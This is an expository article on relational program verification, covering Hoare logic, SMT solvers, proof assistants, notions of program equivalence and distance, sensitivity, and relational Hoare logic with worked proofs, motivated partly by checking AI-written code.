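# Proving how far two programs can differ: quantitative relational verification and AI-written code

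## Background: programs, specifications and proofs

Relational verification means proving statements about two programs together. A typical statement is that a rewritten program returns the same result as the original on every input, or a result within some stated distance of it. Such a statement, about two program runs at once, is a *relational property*. The trusted or original program is the *reference program*, and the new one being checked is the *candidate program*. The methods developed through work on compilers and software maintenance, and they are also useful now that AI systems write and rewrite large amounts of code. They build on older techniques for proving things about a single program, so this section starts with those.

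### Programs and Hoare triples

A program's *state* at any moment of a run is the assignment of values to all its variables. For the purposes of a proof, a program takes a starting state and either stops in a final state or runs forever. This model does not include running time or memory use.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program should do. The standard notation goes back to the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who proposed it in 1969. A *Hoare triple* has the form {P} S {Q}, where S is the program, P is a condition on the starting state (the *precondition*) and Q is a condition on the final state (the *postcondition*). It means that if P holds when S starts, Q holds when S finishes. Here is one for a program of two lines, where := sets the variable on the left to the value on the right:

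```
{ x ≥ 0 }
x := x + 1
y := 2 * x
{ y ≥ 2 }
```

The proof works backwards by substitution. For y ≥ 2 to hold after the last line, 2·x ≥ 2 must hold before it. For 2·x ≥ 2 to hold after the line above, 2·(x + 1) ≥ 2 must hold before that line. This simplifies to x ≥ 0, which is the precondition. The proof covers every non-negative x and doesn't require running the program.

Every proof about a program relies on a model of the machine, and this one assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. Many languages have 32-bit integers that wrap around to negative values above 2,147,483,647. With those integers the triple is false, because a large enough x makes y negative.

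### Loops

Substitution is enough for straight-line code. A loop needs something more, since the number of passes depends on the input. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, go through Hoare's own example, which divides x by y by repeated subtraction and leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r (all values are non-negative integers):

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r:
    r := r - y
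    q := q + 1
```

A proof about a loop needs a *loop invariant*. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, define it by two conditions: the set-up code before the loop makes the invariant true, and each pass through the loop body leaves it true if it was true at the start of the pass. The invariant may be false partway through a pass. If both conditions hold, it is still true when the loop stops, however many passes that took.

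For the division program, the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds after the set-up, when r is x and q is 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which increases y·q by y, so the sum does not change. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes from (17, 0) to (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5·q is 17 every time. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, which together with the invariant means that q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

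If y is 0, the loop never stops, because subtracting 0 from r leaves it unchanged. The triple is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this *partial correctness*. *Total correctness* adds a proof that the program stops, which usually means finding a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero. Here r is such a quantity if the precondition requires y > 0. Many tools for comparing programs likewise prove only that two programs agree whenever both finish, so a candidate program that never stops passes the check.

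Checking an invariant is routine, but finding one can be very hard. In *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic*, Naumann (2020) describes finding invariants as the real difficulty of program verification.

### SMT solvers and proof assistants

Software does the checking for all but small programs. An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula that mixes logic with things like arithmetic and arrays, and tries to decide whether any values of the variables make it true. To prove a claim, a verification tool sends the solver the claim's negation. If the solver returns "unsat", no values satisfy the negation, so the claim has no counterexample and is proved.

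Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give a worked case, a function that walks through a list and keeps a running upper bound. Its postcondition is that the returned bound is at least as large as every element, and the invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element so far. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, the verifier sends the solver these facts:

- the old bound is at least as large as every element before position i;
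- the new bound is the larger of the old bound and element i;
- some element up to and including position i exceeds the new bound.

The last line is the negated goal. If the offending element comes before position i, the old invariant rules it out. If it is element i itself, the definition of the new bound rules it out. So the answer is "unsat". The real query for this small step is about 6,000 lines long because it includes many axioms about lists and other standard constructs.

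A solver may return "unknown" or run out of time, and a careful tool treats both as a failure to prove. The verification system in *Schwarz* (2026), for instance, accepts a step only on "unsat". Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on 4,086 queries from projects that engineers had already verified with the solver Z3, so nearly all of the queries were provable. The established solver cvc5 settled 90.5% of them within ten seconds and 95.3% within a minute. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

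An "unsat" answer also has to be trustworthy. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code and cvc5 about 358,000, and researchers have found bugs in solvers. Sundance is a smaller solver, with 13,612 lines, and it attaches to each "unsat" a proof that a separate program can check.

*Proof assistants* rely on that separation. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) defines them, the user states a theorem in a formal language and writes a proof, and the program checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best-known examples, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists the C compiler CompCert among the software verified in Rocq. Much of a proof assistant's software helps to build proofs, but only a small core, the *kernel*, determines whether a finished proof is valid. The kernel applies the same check whether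 the proof came from a mathematician, a buggy script or a language model.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that allowed a malicious program to present a false statement as a proved theorem (Lean, 2026). Partly because of this risk, several groups have written independent kernels for Lean. If two kernels disagree, at least one of them has a bug, as the developers pointed out in a June talk (Lean, 2026).

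A kernel cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) notes that a formal proof is only as valuable as the match between the formal claim and the intended one. For example, a version of the upper-bound function that ignored the list and always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy the same postcondition, and a verifier would rightly accept it.

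### Testing, soundness and completeness

Most programmers compare two versions of a program by running both on the same sampled inputs and checking whether the results differ, a practice known as *differential testing*. It takes little effort, it exercises the real compiler and machine, and any difference it finds comes with an input that anyone can rerun. But it covers only the sampled inputs, while a proof covers every input that meets the precondition. Trying all 2^64 possible inputs to a function of two 32-bit integers would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second.

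*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) describes how errors go undetected when a fix corrects one path through the code but changes an output that another part of the program reads, and no test exercises that part. It cites earlier research on major operating systems, which found that between 14.8% and 24.4% of released fixes were themselves wrong.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, given its stated assumptions. It is *complete* if it accepts every true claim. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Verification tools generally keep soundness and give up some completeness.

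The tool of Charalambous and colleagues avoids analysing a function again at every call by replacing the old version of the function with a *contract*, a summary that permits everything the function can do and possibly more. If the two versions agree under this summary, they also agree without it. But the summary may permit an output that the function never produces, and then the tool reports a difference that does not exist. On EqBench-C, a collection of C program pairs with known answers, the tool gave no false proofs among the pairs it decided. It also found nine pairs that the collection had wrongly labelled as equivalent.

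### Why no method settles every case

One might hope for a checker that is both sound and complete and always answers. For equivalence of arbitrary programs there cannot be one. The problem is *undecidable*, and a short argument shows why. Take any program P with a fixed input, and build two functions from it:

```
A(n): run P for n steps; return 1 if P has stopped by then, otherwise 0
B(n): return 0
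```

Both functions always finish. They are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore reveal, for any program whatever, whether it ever stops. This is the halting problem, and it has been clear since Alan Turing's work of 1936 that no program can solve it in general. (The pair is also unkind to testing. If P stops after ten billion steps, A and B agree on every smaller n.)

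So every method has to restrict the programs it handles or sometimes fail to answer, and most do some of both. One example is the Regression Verification Tool (RVT). Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) explain in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that RVT turns loops into recursive functions (functions that call themselves). It then replaces the inner calls in both programs with a single unknown function, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The resulting programs have no loops or recursion, so their equivalence is decidable.

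This method works only if the two programs make their inner calls with matching arguments. Suppose one function sums a list from front to back and the other sums it from back to front. The totals are obviously equal, but the inner calls never match, and even Sayedoff and Strichman's improved version of RVT cannot match them.

### Properties that need two runs

A single run can show that an ordinary Hoare triple is false, if it starts in a permitted state and ends in a wrong one. Showing that a program violates determinism, the requirement that the same input always gives the same output, takes two runs. For example, one run might return 3 on input 5 and another return 4 on the same input. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) uses determinism as its example of a *2-safety* property, one whose violation always shows up in some pair of finite runs.

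*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave the wider class its name. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a program's possible runs. The paper's main examples come from security, such as the rule that what secret users do must not affect what public users see. Another example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, where whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

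Equivalence is also a property of two runs, but the runs come from different programs. To reduce it to ordinary verification, one renames the variables so that the programs cannot interfere, runs one after the other on the same arbitrary input, and asserts at the end that the outputs are equal. The result is a single program with a single postcondition, so any standard verifier applies. However, the verifier must then determine what each program computes from beginning to end, even if the two differ in only one line. Relational Hoare logic exists largely to avoid this work by reasoning about the two programs side by side.

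### The old program as the specification

Verification needs a specification, and for most software nobody has written one. Charalambous and colleagues note that even safety-critical code rarely comes with machine-checkable conditions on each function. But an earlier version of the program usually exists. If the task is to make code faster or tidier without changing its behaviour, the earlier version can serve as the specification, because the right output for any input is the one it already gives. Sayedoff and Strichman acknowledge that this is a weaker notion of correctness, since the old version may have bugs, but it can be used for large programs where a full specification is infeasible.

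Requiring two programs to give the same answer can be too strict when they compute with fractions or very large numbers. Computers usually store these as *floating-point numbers*, which work like scientific notation in base two, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 the numbers it can store lie 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Then (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 in exact arithmetic. Reordering a sum can therefore change its result, and the front-to-back and back-to-front list sums, which always agree on whole numbers of unlimited size, may disagree on floating-point numbers. Programmers often reorder sums to make code run faster on graphics processors, and a checker that required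 identical output would reject much of that work.

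## What it can mean for two programs to be close

A checker that accepts reordered sums needs a definition of "close enough". There are several, and the same two programs can be close under one definition but not under another. Below, P is the reference program and P′ is the candidate.

### Exact relations

P and P′ are *fully equivalent* if they finish on the same inputs and return the same output on each, even where P's output is wrong.

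*Partial equivalence* asks for less about finishing, and researchers define it in two ways. The usual definition, which Sayedoff and Strichman use, is that whenever both programs finish on an input, they return the same output. Charalambous and colleagues instead require agreement on every input where the old version finishes, so the new version has to finish there too. Take this factorial function, which never stops when n is negative:

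```
r := 1
while n ≠ 0:
    r := r * n
    n := n - 1
return r
```

A candidate that returns the same factorials and immediately returns 0 for negative n satisfies both definitions, but one that loops forever on every input satisfies only the usual definition.

The usual definition is also weak because it is not transitive, and so not an equivalence relation, as Ciobâcă, Lucanu and Buruiană (2020) point out in *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs*. Suppose A returns 1, B loops forever and C returns 2. A and B never both finish, so they are partially equivalent, and so are B and C. But A and C always disagree. The one-way definition avoids this problem because if A finishes, B must finish with the same answer, and then so must C.

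The tool of Charalambous and colleagues assumes that both versions finish, so its guarantee does not cover a change that makes the new version hang. One remedy is to prove termination separately. Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, give one proof rule for partial equivalence and another for *mutual termination*, which means the two programs finish on the same inputs. Together, the two results amount to full equivalence.

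*Conditional equivalence* is meant for bug fixes. It requires the programs to agree only on inputs where the old version had a chosen property that marks correct behaviour. *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis* (Sarker, Satter and Bultan, 2026) describes a suitable case from the Linux kernel. Some graphics code reserved 8 bytes of memory for each rectangle in a list, and a user's program set the number of rectangles. Above 536,870,911 rectangles, the number of bytes no longer fit in 32 bits, and the code could access memory outside the list. The patched version returns an error for those numbers. The two versions are not fully equivalent, but they are conditionally equivalent if the property is that every memory access stays in bounds.

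One can also compare only part of the output. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that is meant to shrink a box but doesn't shrink its height. Fixing this bug changes the function's output, but a caller that reads only the width gets the same result as before.

Whether two programs can be proved equivalent depends on the model of the machine, as with any proof about a program. Ciobâcă and colleagues compare two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to n. One calls itself and leaves n additions pending, and the other keeps a running total. Their method proves the two equivalent if memory for pending calls is unlimited, but correctly fails to do so if that memory is limited. On an ordinary Windows laptop, the first function crashed from n = 43,340 upwards, while the second kept working.

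### Distance between outputs

For programs that return numbers, the simplest quantitative relation is an *absolute tolerance*: |P(x) − P′(x)| ≤ ε for every permitted input x. A tolerance of 0.5 is very strict for results around a million and useless for results around 0.001. A *relative tolerance* divides the difference by the size of the reference result: |P(x) − P′(x)| / |P(x)| ≤ ε. The ratio is undefined where P(x) is 0, and the condition becomes very strict near 0. *Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) also describes error in *units in the last place*, a measure that counts the floating-point numbers between the two results and works for both large and small values.

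Relative error depends on direction, and successive errors don't add up to the total. Going from 1 to 2 is an error of 100%, but going from 2 to 1 is an error of 50%. Two successive errors of 100%, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4, make a total error of 300%. To avoid both problems, Kellison and Hsu measure the distance between two non-zero numbers of the same sign as |ln(x/y)|. By this measure, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart in either direction, and 1 and 4 are exactly twice as far apart. For small errors, this distance is nearly the same as relative error. For example, it is 0.00995 for a 1% increase.

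A single ε is not useful when the candidate is accurate on some inputs and far off on others. *Effectful Program Distancing* (Dal Lago and Gavazzo, 2022) discusses a hardware approximation that replaces 1/√x with the line 2.08 − 1.1911x. For x between 0.5 and 1, the relative error stays below 11.11%. At x = 4, the right answer is 0.5 but the line gives −2.68, and over all positive inputs the difference has no upper limit. An *input-dependent bound* replaces ε with a function b, so that |P(x) − P′(x)| ≤ b(x). A tolerance with a precondition, such as "within 11.11% if x is between 0.5 and 1", is a crude version of such a bound.

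### Sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how far apart one program's outputs can be on two inputs, relative to the distance between those inputs. A program Q has sensitivity K if inputs at distance d always give outputs at distance at most K·d, that is, |Q(x) − Q(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|. Multiplying by 3 has sensitivity 3, and halving has sensitivity 0.5. A program that returns 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise has no finite sensitivity, because two inputs on either side of 0 can be arbitrarily close and still give outputs 1 apart.

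K depends on how one measures distance. With absolute distance, squaring has no finite sensitivity over all numbers. For example, 1,000 and 1,001 are 1 apart, but their squares are 2,001 apart. With Kellison and Hsu's logarithmic distance, squaring has sensitivity 2 everywhere, because ln(x²/y²) is twice ln(x/y).

### Running cost and random outputs

Two programs can return identical outputs and still use different amounts of time or memory. In one of the two functions that add up the numbers from 1 to n, the memory for pending calls grows with n, while in the other it stays constant. To compare resource use, one chooses what to count (steps, memory accesses, bytes) and then bounds cost(P′, x) − cost(P, x), usually by a formula in the size of the input. Unlike a distance, this difference can be negative, so a negative upper bound proves that the candidate P′ uses less of the chosen resource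 than P.

A program that makes random choices may return different outputs on the same input, so it is more informative to compare two programs' output distributions for a given input than single outputs. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) uses two distances between such distributions. The first is *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of |p(v) − p′(v)| over all possible outputs v, where p(v) and p′(v) are the probabilities that P and P′ return v. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two programs assign to the same event. If P returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and P′ returns 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, the distance is 0.01.

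*Kantorovich distance* also takes into account how far apart the outputs are. One can think of it as the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. (The formal definition takes a minimum over couplings.) The two measures can disagree completely:

- If P always returns 0 and P′ always returns 0.001, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, and the Kantorovich distance is 0.001.
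- If P always returns 0 and P′ returns 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, the total variation distance is 0.001 and the Kantorovich distance is 1,000.

### The share of inputs that disagree

Sarker and colleagues count the inputs on which two programs differ and divide by the number of possible inputs. They call two programs "partially equivalent" if they agree on some inputs but not others, a usage unrelated to termination. Their tool first turns each program into a formula that relates inputs to outputs. It then splits the range of inputs in half and uses a solver to check, for each half, whether the programs agree on all of it or none of it. If neither is true, the tool splits that half again, down to a preset depth. Ranges that are still mixed at the end do not count as agreement, so the reported share of agreement is a lower bound.

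For the Linux rectangle patch, the programs disagree on every input above 536,870,911, which is 87.5% of all 32-bit values. Another Linux patch changes the result only for the 56 inputs from 8 to 63, out of 2^32. A patch to the video software FFmpeg changes the result for a single input, 0.

These figures give every possible input the same weight. An ordinary program seems unlikely to request half a billion rectangles, so the patch with the 87.5% figure may well affect nobody in normal use. The original and patched programs are conditionally equivalent, and a user would probably call the patch a perfect fix. Sarker and colleagues note that a patch must affect many inputs if many inputs trigger the bug. They suggest using the figure to decide how much testing a patch needs.

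### Why small differences add up

Unlike exact equality, closeness within ε is not transitive. If A and B differ by at most 0.001, and so do B and C, then we can conclude only that A and C differ by at most 0.002. This follows from the triangle inequality, |A(x) − C(x)| ≤ |A(x) − B(x)| + |B(x) − C(x)|.

The same holds for longer chains. After 20 successive edits, each within 0.001 of the version before, the last version is only guaranteed to be within 0.02 of the original. The difference reaches 0.02 if every edit raises the result by 0.001. A checker with a tolerance of 0.001 would then accept all 20 edits but reject the final program if it were compared with the original. Relative errors compound, so 20 increases of 0.1% produce a total increase of 2.02%, slightly more than 2%.

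The simple precaution is to keep the original as the reference program and compare each new version with it directly. This may make the proof harder, because two programs 20 edits apart look less alike than two consecutive versions.

### Differences in programs made of parts

Chains of edits are one way for differences to build up. Another is for one program to feed its result into a second. Suppose P′ replaces P and Q′ replaces Q in a program that runs P first and then runs Q on the result. Suppose also that:

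- P and P′ differ by at most ε₁ on every input;
- Q and Q′ differ by at most ε₂ on every input;
- Q has sensitivity K.

The original program returns Q(P(x)) and the new one returns Q′(P′(x)). To compare them, take the mixed program Q(P′(x)) as a halfway point. The first step, from Q(P(x)) to Q(P′(x)), runs the same Q on two inputs that are at most ε₁ apart, so the results differ by at most K·ε₁. The second step, from Q(P′(x)) to Q′(P′(x)), runs Q and Q′ on the same input, so the results differ by at most ε₂. By the triangle inequality, the two composed programs differ by at most

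K·ε₁ + ε₂.

With K = 3, ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.02, the bound is 3 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. No smaller bound is correct in general. For example, if P returns x, P′ returns x + 0.01, Q returns 3y and Q′ returns 3y + 0.02, then the original program returns 3x and the new one returns 3x + 0.05.

The argument uses the sensitivity of Q but not of Q′. This is convenient for floating-point programs, where Q is the exact calculation and Q′ is the rounded one, because Kellison and Hsu note that the rounded version of a function need not have the same sensitivity as the exact one.

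They apply the rule to a program that computes x⁴ by squaring twice and rounding after each squaring. If u is the largest error from one rounding, the first squaring contributes u. The second squaring doubles that error and adds its own, so the total is 2u + u = 3u. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) describes the two terms as the error that the second squaring magnifies and the error it produces locally. A third squaring would bring the total to 2 × 3u + u = 7u, and in general n squarings give (2ⁿ − 1)·u. For 20 squarings that is about a million times u, whereas 20 successive edits to a single program give 20 times the error of one edit.

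### When the distance is itself a function

The composition rule requires a single number for the distance between P and P′, and sometimes the only correct number is infinity. A common example in this literature is replacing sin x with x, which saves computation and is very accurate near 0. The error is 0.00017 at x = 0.1 but about 100.5 at x = 100, and it grows without limit as x increases.

*A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations* (Westbrook and Chaudhuri, 2013) proposed that the error of a function should itself be a function. *Differential Logical Relations, Part I* (Dal Lago, Gavazzo and Yoshimizu, 2019) developed this idea into a general theory, called *differential logical relations*. In this theory, a distance d between two functions f and g takes an input x and an input error a, and returns an output error d(x, a). The distance is valid if, whenever y is within a of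 x, f(x) and g(y) differ by at most d(x, a), and so do f(y) and g(x).

For the sine and its replacement, a valid distance is

d(x, a) = |sin x − x| + a.

The proof again uses the triangle inequality. If y is within a of x, then |sin x − y| ≤ |sin x − x| + |x − y|, and the last term is at most a. The condition with x and y swapped follows similarly, because the sine has sensitivity 1. With an input error of 0.01, the output error is at most 0.0102 at x = 0.1 and at most 2.87 at x = 3.

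These distances compose too. If d is a distance between P and P′, and e is a distance between Q and Q′, then the composed programs are at distance e(P(x), d(x, a)). The error after the first program becomes the input error for the second, and e is evaluated at the value P produced. The earlier rule is the special case in which P and P′ start from the same input and end up ε₁ apart, and e(y, b) = K·b + ε₂. The result is then K·ε₁ + ε₂.

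As a result, a function is usually not at distance zero from itself. The function that returns its input unchanged has distance d(x, a) = a from itself, because an error of a in the input produces an error of a in the output. Only constant functions have self-distance zero. A function's distance from itself is therefore a more detailed version of its sensitivity.

The approach is most useful for functions that take other functions as inputs. Such functions are common. A numerical integration routine, for instance, takes the function to integrate. For example, one caller might receive a function g and compute g(g(0.1)), while another computes g(1000). If g changes from sin(x) to x, the first caller's result changes by 0.00033 and the second's by about 999. No single number for the distance between sin(x) and x gives both a useful bound for the first caller and a true one for the second. With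 d, one can work out each caller's error from the inputs that caller uses.

Even when a single number measures the distance between two functions, a small distance does not guarantee that a program using them will give similar results. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone (2026), in *On the Metric Nature of (Differential) Logical Relations*, analyse a program that estimates the slope of a function f at x as (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, for a small step h. Replacing f with another function at distance d changes the estimate by at most (d(x + h, a) + d(x, a)) / h, where a is the error in x. Suppose the two functions are within 0.001 of each other everywhere, h is 0.001 and x is exact. The bound is then (0.001 + 0.001) / 0.001 = 2, and some pairs of functions reach it, for example with slope estimates of −1 and 1.

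With this much detail, there may be no single best distance. The natural standard for exact equivalence is that no surrounding program can produce different results with the two pieces of code. If distance were defined in the same way, as the largest difference that any surrounding program can produce, even a small difference could become as large as one wants, because a surrounding program can add a value to itself repeatedly. Dal Lago, Hoshino and Pistone show that their distances need not have a counterpart to the natural standard for equivalence.

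### Some hard cases

The table applies four measures to three made-up pairs of programs that all finish on every input. In the first pair, the candidate's result is 1,000,000 too high on one of 2^32 possible inputs and correct on the rest. In the second, it is 1,000 too high on one input in a million, 1,000 too low on a different one in a million, and correct on the rest. In the third, it is 0.0001 too high on every input. The averages give every input the same weight.

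| | One bad input | Rare errors that cancel | Tiny error everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Share of inputs that disagree | 0.00000002% | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Average size of the difference | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

None of the pairs is fully or partially equivalent. Only the third pair is close under an absolute tolerance of 0.001. Measured by the share of inputs on which the two programs disagree, the first two pairs are extremely close and the third is as far apart as possible.

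The pair with one bad input is conditionally equivalent if the reference program was wrong on that input, as with the FFmpeg patch. If the reference program was right, the candidate has a new bug that a million random tests would have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting. An input-dependent bound describes the pair exactly, since it is 1,000,000 at the bad input and zero everywhere else. Whether the replacement is safe then depends on whether the program can receive that input.

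The pair with cancelling errors shows no difference if we compare average outputs, and only a small one if we average the size of the difference. Only the largest difference and the input-dependent bound reveal the errors of 1,000. Comparing the distribution of outputs over random inputs can mislead even more. Suppose P returns its input, a single bit, and P′ returns the opposite bit. Over random inputs, each program returns 0 half the time, so the two distributions are identical even though the programs disagree on every input. This is why the distances for randomized programs compare the output distributions for each input separately.

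Averages also depend on how often each input comes up, which one might estimate from past data if the program processes sensor readings. But if the program takes input from strangers, an attacker can send the worst input every time, making the average size of the difference 1,000.

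## Relational Hoare logic: reasoning about two programs side by side

*Relational Hoare logic* is the basic system for proving a bound on the largest difference between two programs. It extends Hoare triples from one program to two. Benton (2004) introduced it in *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations* to show that compiler optimizations preserve what a program does.

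### Statements about two programs

A statement in this logic has the form

{R} P ~ P′ {S}

where R and S are relations between a state of P and a state of P′. It means that if the two programs start in states that satisfy R, they finish in states that satisfy S. A prime marks the variables of P′, so x = x′ means that x has the same value in both programs.

S can be weaker than full equality. Suppose P is `z := x; y := z` and P′ is just `z := x`. Then {x = x′} P ~ P′ {z = z′} is true, and its postcondition doesn't mention y. As Naumann explains, this justifies deleting the assignment to y if no later code reads y. S can also be a tolerance, such as |z − z′| ≤ 0.01, which makes the statement quantitative.

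### The main rules

The first group of rules compares two programs with the same structure. A, A′, B and B′ stand for pieces of code, and b and b′ for conditions:

```
assignment    {S with e in place of x, and e′ in place of x′}
              x := e  ~  x′ := e′  {S}

sequence      if   {R} A ~ A′ {T}  and  {T} B ~ B′ {S}
              then {R} A; B ~ A′; B′ {S}

consequence   if   R1 implies R,  {R} A ~ A′ {S},  and S implies S1
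              then {R1} A ~ A′ {S1}

conditional   if   R implies that b and b′ are both true or both false,
                   {R and b} A ~ A′ {S}  and  {R and not b} B ~ B′ {S}
              then {R} if b then A else B ~ if b′ then A′ else B′ {S}

loop          if   I implies that b and b′ are both true or both false,
                   and {I and b} A ~ A′ {I}
              then {I} while b do A ~ while b′ do A′ {I and not b}
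```

Olmedo's *Probabilistic Relational Hoare Logic I* gives a small example that uses the first three. The reference program is `x := y + 1; z := y + 1`. The candidate, `x := y + 1; z := x`, avoids the second addition. The claim is that if y = y′ at the start, then x = x′ and z = z′ at the end.

As with a single program, the proof works backwards by substitution. For z = z′ to hold after the last lines, y + 1 = x′ must hold before them, along with x = x′. For both of these to hold after the first lines, y + 1 = y′ + 1 must hold at the start. This follows from y = y′, so the rule of consequence completes the proof.

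In the loop rule, I is a *relational invariant*, a relation that holds each time both programs reach the head of their loops. The rule also requires the two loop conditions to agree whenever I holds, so that the loops make the same number of passes.

These rules require the two programs to have closely matching structure. Kfoury (2018), in *Hoare Logic and Variations*, points out that they cannot relate a program to the same program followed by `skip`, an instruction that does nothing. The logic therefore also has *one-sided rules*, which advance one program and leave the other where it is. For an assignment `x := e`, the one-sided rule substitutes `e` for `x` in the relation and leaves the other program's variables unchanged. The one-sided conditional rule compares each branch separately with the whole other program.

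One-sided rules let us compare conditionals whose conditions always have opposite truth values. Olmedo's example is `if b then x := 0 else x := 1` against `if not b then x := 1 else x := 0`. Applying the one-sided rule to both programs gives four combinations of branches. Two assign the same value to x. The other two assign different values, but they can't occur when the starting states are equal, because b would have to be true in one program and false in the other.

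Moving a calculation out of a loop also takes a one-sided step:

```
Reference                     Candidate

                              x := y + 1
while i ≤ 10:                 while i ≤ 10:
    x := y + 1                    i := i + x
    i := i + x
```

The candidate runs its first line alone, which makes x′ = y′ + 1. The loop invariant is i = i′, y = y′ and x′ = y′ + 1. In each pass, the reference runs `x := y + 1` alone, which makes x = x′, and then both programs run `i := i + x`. So i and y agree at the end, but x may differ, because if i starts above 10, the loop makes no passes and only the candidate assigns x. Kfoury states a version of the example that also requires x to agree, which is false in this case.

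### What the logic says about termination

In Benton's logic, two programs that start in related states must either both finish or both run forever. Many later versions cover only pairs of runs that both finish, as does the usual definition of partial equivalence. The difference is easy to miss. Kfoury's notes, for instance, describe Benton's version in words, but their formal definition covers only runs that finish.

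The loop rule fits both readings because neither loop can stop while the other continues. To prove that the loops do stop, Olmedo adds a quantity that decreases with each iteration, as in a total-correctness proof for a single program. One such quantity is enough for both loops.

Termination matters more when we combine a proof about P and P′ with one about P′ and P″ to conclude something about P and P″. Naumann notes that the combination is sound under Benton's reading but not under the weaker one, for the same reason that partial equivalence is not transitive.

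### A proof with a tolerance

Suppose the reference program adds up n numbers, and the candidate program rounds each number to within δ before adding it:

```
Reference                     Candidate

s := 0                        s := 0
i := 0                        i := 0
while i < n:                  while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]                 s := s + round(a[i])
    i := i + 1                    i := i + 1
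```

Both programs receive the same list a and the same non-negative n. The only fact we need about `round` is that |round(v) − v| ≤ δ for every v. The additions are exact here, so all the error comes from rounding the elements.

The relational invariant is that i = i′, that i is between 0 and n, and that

|s − s′| ≤ i·δ.

After the set-up, i, i′, s and s′ are all 0, so the invariant holds. The loop conditions agree because i = i′ and both programs have the same n.

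Now consider one pass. For the invariant to hold after it, substitution shows that three things must hold before it:

- i + 1 = i′ + 1;
- i + 1 is between 0 and n;
- |(s + a[i]) − (s′ + round(a[i′]))| ≤ (i + 1)·δ.

The first follows from i = i′. The second follows from the loop condition i < n, since i and n are whole numbers. For the third, we can replace i′ with i and regroup the terms:

|(s − s′) + (a[i] − round(a[i]))| ≤ |s − s′| + |a[i] − round(a[i])| ≤ i·δ + δ = (i + 1)·δ.

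So the pass preserves the invariant. When the loops stop, i ≥ n, and the invariant ensures that i ≤ n, so i = n. The final sums therefore differ by at most n·δ. Both loops stop because n − i falls by 1 on every pass.

If the candidate rounds to three decimal places, δ is 0.0005. For n = 1,000 the bound is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. Some lists reach this bound. For example, if every element is 0.0005 and `round` rounds halves up, the reference program returns 0.5 and the candidate returns 1. On most lists the errors partly cancel. For example, 0.3333 and 0.6667 round to 0.333 and 0.667, and both sums are exactly 1. The invariant covers the worst case, so the bound does not shrink when errors cancel.

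The proof depends on rounding not affecting the loop conditions. Suppose the loops instead ran until the total reached 100. The exact total might be 99.9998 when the rounded one is 100. The candidate would then stop, while the reference would add another element, which could be any size. The two results may therefore be far apart, so it is right that the loop rule does not apply to this pair.

### One after the other, or interleaved

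A standard verifier for single programs can also check the n·δ bound, if we first combine the two programs into one. The simplest way is the reduction described earlier, running one after the other with renamed variables, which researchers call *self-composition*. (The name comes from comparing a program with a copy of itself, but the method also works for two different programs.)

```
s := 0; i := 0
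while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
s′ := 0; i′ := 0
while i′ < n:
    s′ := s′ + round(a[i′])
    i′ := i′ + 1
```

The goal is still |s − s′| ≤ n·δ. But when the second loop starts, the first has finished, and its intermediate totals are gone. The invariant |s − s′| ≤ i·δ is no longer available, because s is already the complete sum while s′ is still 0. Instead, the first loop's invariant has to say exactly what s is:

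s = a[0] + a[1] + … + a[i − 1].

The second loop needs a similar description of s′. Then someone has to prove by induction on n that the two complete sums differ by at most n·δ. The inductive step is the same triangle inequality as before. SMT solvers have no built-in operation for a sum with a variable number of terms, so the user typically has to define one and guide the induction.

A *product program* interleaves the two programs instead:

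```
s := 0; s′ := 0
i := 0; i′ := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    s′ := s′ + round(a[i′])
    i := i + 1
    i′ := i′ + 1
```

Now |s − s′| ≤ i·δ is an ordinary loop invariant, and the verifier can check it with simple arithmetic, without proving that either program computes a sum.

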